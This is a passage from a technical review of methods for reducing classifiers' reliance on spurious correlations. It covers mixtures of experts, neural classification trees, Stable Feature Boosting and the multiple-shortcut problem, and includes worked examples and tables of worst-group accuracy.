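The method uses two copies of ResNet-18, one meant to learn the intended features and the other the biases. Four experts take features from both networks, one expert after each block. Each expert contains a classifier for the biases, trained with a loss that favours easily learned examples, and a classifier for the intended task. Further training combines one image's intended features with another image's bias features, and trains the expert to keep the same prediction. Every expert trains on every image, so the gate cannot leave an expert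 short of minority examples.

The main test used handwritten digits with seven spurious attributes, including colour, position and background texture, at a correlation strength of 0.95:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 53.9% |
| Experts after the last block only | 52.1% |
| Experts after all blocks, no other debiasing | 67.5% |
| Full method, plain average instead of gate | 67.8% |
| Full method | 70.4% |

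Most of the gain came from placing experts at several depths, before any other debiasing technique was added. The learned gate accounted for 2.6 points. Its main benefit may have been to limit the damage from the shallowest expert, which was only 48.5% accurate, by giving it 7% of the weight instead of the 25% it would get in a plain average. The best single expert scored 70.7%, slightly more than the whole mixture, and the best expert also matched or slightly beat the mixture on three other data sets.

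The improvement was much smaller on photographs. For lipstick detection in CelebA portraits, accuracy on the worst combination of label and gender rose from 26.0% to 32.7%. The comparison with ResNet-18 does not control for size, since the method uses two ResNet-18s plus the experts.

### Sorting examples by mistakes

Garg and colleagues propose *neural classification trees*, which begin by training a network briefly on the ordinary task. Each class is then split into an easy branch, for the examples the network classified correctly, and a hard branch for the rest. On Waterbirds this gives four outputs: easy landbird, hard landbird, easy waterbird and hard waterbird. The network is trained again to predict these four categories, which can then be split further. At test time the highest of all the outputs determines the class, so the true label is not needed to choose a branch.

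The method relies on the network learning the shortcut first. Suppose that the early classifier's answer matches the attribute with probability 1 − ε, regardless of the label. The share of minority examples among its errors is then

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this share is 0.049/0.068, or 72%, compared with 5% of the training data. If ρ rises to 0.99 and ε stays the same, the share falls to 33%, because errors on the much larger majority outnumber those on the minority.

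The early classifier must not learn too much about the bird. If it were as good as the optimal experts in the worked example, 84% of its errors would be on minority examples, but it would classify almost a third of the minority correctly and leave those examples on the easy branch.

On Waterbirds, the sorting worked fairly well without group labels. The hard branches received 82% of landbirds on water and 74% of waterbirds on land, while the easy branches kept about 90% of the majority groups. On CelebA, the hard branch for blond people received 73% of blond men, but 29% of non-blond women, who are not a small group, also went to a hard branch.

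Worst-group accuracy improved greatly where ERM had failed:

| Data set | ERM | Classification tree | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| CelebA | 40.3% | 86.1% | 89.3% |
| Coloured digits, five classes | 0.0% | 72.9% | 78.5% |
| Digits 0–4 against 5–9, with few 8s | 93.9% | 93.7% | 96.8% |

A fifth test, on skin lesions, used a ranking score, and the tree (0.959) and ERM (0.957) scored nearly the same. The gains also came with a drop in average accuracy, from 97.3% to 92.8% on Waterbirds and from 95.7% to 88.4% on CelebA.

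None of the eight methods in the comparison is a mixture of experts, so these results do not test the claim that standard mixtures collapse to shortcuts. Honda and colleagues' uncontrolled mixture, which did about as well as plain BERT, is a closer test.

Changing only the branches was not enough. When Garg and colleagues trained the new outputs but froze everything before them, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.0% to 42.3%. Retraining the last layer of an ordinary network had worked much better. One possible reason is that the input to the new outputs, a small hidden layer from the first round, kept little information about the bird.

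### The risk-gap theorem

Garg and colleagues justify the separate branches with a theorem about two specialists, one for easy examples (a = y) and one for hard examples (a ≠ y). According to the theorem, any single classifier's error on its worse group exceeds the larger of the two specialists' errors by at least Δ, and Δ is positive whenever the best classifiers for the two groups differ.

The general proof shows only that Δ cannot be negative, and Δ can be zero even when the best classifiers differ. Suppose the easy specialist is wrong on 10% of easy examples, and the hard specialist is wrong on 30% of hard examples and 20% of easy ones. The hard specialist alone has a worst error of 30%, the same as the pair.

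The proof of a positive gap uses a specific model. The background feature z_s has mean +μ_s or −μ_s depending on a, the bird feature z_c has mean +μ_c or −μ_c depending on y, and both have standard deviation 1. A linear classifier adds up the two features with weights. The best weights are (μ_s, μ_c) for easy examples and (−μ_s, μ_c) for hard ones, while the single classifier with the lowest worst-group error ignores the background. With Φ for the standard normal distribution function, the gap is

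Δ = Φ(−μ_c) − Φ(−√(μ_s² + μ_c²)).

For μ_s = 2 and μ_c = 1, the single classifier is wrong 15.9% of the time and the specialists 1.3%, so Δ is 14.6 percentage points.

This comparison assumes that every example has already reached the correct specialist, which reveals the label. If a bird is on water and the example is known to be hard, it must be a landbird. The hard specialist uses the shortcut in reverse, because its negative weight on the background pushes the prediction toward landbird when the background is water. The problem is clearest when μ_c = 0 and the picture contains no information about the bird. The specialists are still right 97.7% of the time, and Δ reaches its maximum of 47.7 points.

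A classifier that sees only the picture cannot get this gain. If all four combinations of bird and background are weighted equally, the background is independent of the label. The best rule then uses only z_c and is right 84.1% of the time for μ_c = 1. A classifier's accuracy on its worst group cannot exceed its average accuracy, so no tree or mixture can exceed 84.1% on its worst group. The single linear classifier that ignores the background reaches this limit.

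The tree's success on Waterbirds and CelebA therefore needs another explanation. A plausible one is that the four outputs approximate the four groups, and training then gives them more equal influence. On Waterbirds, the training loss weights examples on small branches more heavily, and on CelebA, each pass draws the same number of examples from every branch. In the theorem's model, a classifier that knew the four group means and weighted the groups equally would pick the nearest mean, which amounts to deciding by the sign of z_c. The paper's component tests do not include a tree without this balancing, so they cannot confirm the explanation.

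### Adapting the attribute to the test data

The methods so far try to limit the influence of the spurious attribute. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) explores whether a classifier could instead keep the attribute and relearn how it relates to the label on the test data. It proposes Stable Feature Boosting, which uses no labels from the test domain. The method combines one classifier for stable features, whose relation to the label does not change, with another for unstable features. Like a mixture of experts, it has to set how much each component counts, but it does not use a learned gate.

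The stable classifier first labels the test data as well as it can. These *pseudo-labels* contain errors, but the method can estimate how many and correct for them. Let ε₀ and ε₁ be the shares of true 0s and true 1s that receive the right pseudo-label. If q is the probability of pseudo-label 1 given the unstable feature, the probability of the true label 1 is

(q + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1).

This formula requires the stable feature to be informative about the label in the test domain, and the stable and unstable features to be independent given the label. Under the same conditions, the final log-odds are the sum of the two classifiers' log-odds minus the overall log-odds of label 1.

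In one of the paper's synthetic tests of the correction, the stable feature matches the label 75% of the time in every domain. The attribute matches it 95% and 70% of the time in two training domains, but only 10% of the time in the test domain.

1. The method draws each pseudo-label at random, using the stable classifier's probabilities of 75% and 25%. A pseudo-label is therefore right with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625.
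2. Among test examples with attribute 1, only 10% have true label 1. The share with pseudo-label 1 is 0.1 × 0.625 + 0.9 × 0.375 = 0.40.
3. The correction gives (0.40 + 0.625 − 1)/(1.25 − 1) = 0.10, the true share.

The method thus detects that the attribute's correlation with the label has reversed. Because the reversed attribute is more reliable than the stable feature, using it raises the best possible accuracy from 75% to 90%. In the experiment, ERM scored 9.9%, a method that used only the stable feature scored 74.9%, and the adapted classifier scored 89.2%.

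In the earlier worked example, the same procedure would learn to ignore the background on uncorrelated test data and would score 84.1%. On reversed data it would score 96.0%, compared with 35.2% for the original optimal experts. A spurious attribute does harm when the classifier relies on the attribute's training correlation with the label after that correlation has changed. A gate that adapted to each domain could avoid this without discarding the attribute.

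Adaptation also raised accuracy on coloured digits, from about 70% to 88.1%. The gains on PACS, the collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, were only 2.1 to 2.9 points. On tissue slides from different hospitals, all the methods performed similarly after careful tuning.

The procedure starts from a stable classifier with well-calibrated probabilities, and shortcut learning makes such a classifier hard to obtain. If the classifier relied on the background, its pseudo-labels would reproduce the old correlation whatever the test data contained. The method also needs enough unlabelled test data from one domain to estimate the new relation, so it could not adapt to a single unusual photograph.

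### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

Real images often contain several shortcuts. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) that methods for reducing reliance on one shortcut often increased reliance on others. They built UrbanCars, a data set for telling urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the label in 95% of training images. They do so independently, so both cues mislead in only 0.25% of images.

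The worked example shows that this can happen even in an optimal classifier. Add a second spurious attribute with ρ = 0.95, independent of the first once the label is known. The log-odds are now 2z_c plus or minus ln 19 for each attribute. The table compares this classifier with one that has lost all access to the background:

| Images | Share in training | Uses both attributes | Background removed |
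|---|---|---|---|
| Neither attribute misleads | 90.25% | almost 100% | 99.3% |
| Only the background misleads | 4.75% | 84.1% | 99.3% |
| Only the object misleads | 4.75% | 84.1% | 31.8% |
| Both mislead | 0.25% | 2.6% | 31.8% |

Removing the background fixes the errors it caused, but accuracy falls from 84.1% to 31.8% when only the object is misleading. This happens because the classifier has lost the background evidence that used to cancel the object's influence, not because it gives the object more weight. A gate that no longer sorts by background could expose a second shortcut in the same way, so experimenters should test each shortcut separately. Worst-group accuracy alone would not reveal this problem, because it rises from 2.6% to 31.8%.

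Li, Evtimov and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. When they added a similar watermark to all the test images, a standard ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. A ResNet-50 trained on images with altered textures, to reduce its reliance on texture, gained 52 points on cartons, but its overall accuracy fell by only 17.3 points. It therefore relied more on the watermark than the standard model by one measure and less by the other.

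### Which labels and tuning data do the methods need?

A method may need no group labels for training but still depend on data that reveal the test-time shift. The table separates the two requirements:

| Method | Information beyond class labels | Data for choosing settings |
|---|---|---|
| Honda and colleagues' mixture | None | In-distribution only |
| DiSCO | None | Out-of-distribution validation data |
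| *Partition-and-Debias* | None, but some training images must contradict the biases | Not described in the main text |
| Classification trees | None | Validation data without group labels |
| Stable Feature Boosting | Several training domains and unlabelled test data | A domain with a different correlation, in the synthetic tests |

The entry for classification trees needs a qualification because the validation sets used for tuning, even without group labels, contain many examples of the cases that are rare in training. In the Waterbirds validation set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, and in the validation set for coloured digits, colour is not correlated with class.

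A remedy may appear to work only when its settings are tuned with out-of-distribution data. Honda and colleagues reran seven other methods, tuning them on in-distribution data only. On PAWS, none of the seven scored higher than plain BERT's 36.7%.
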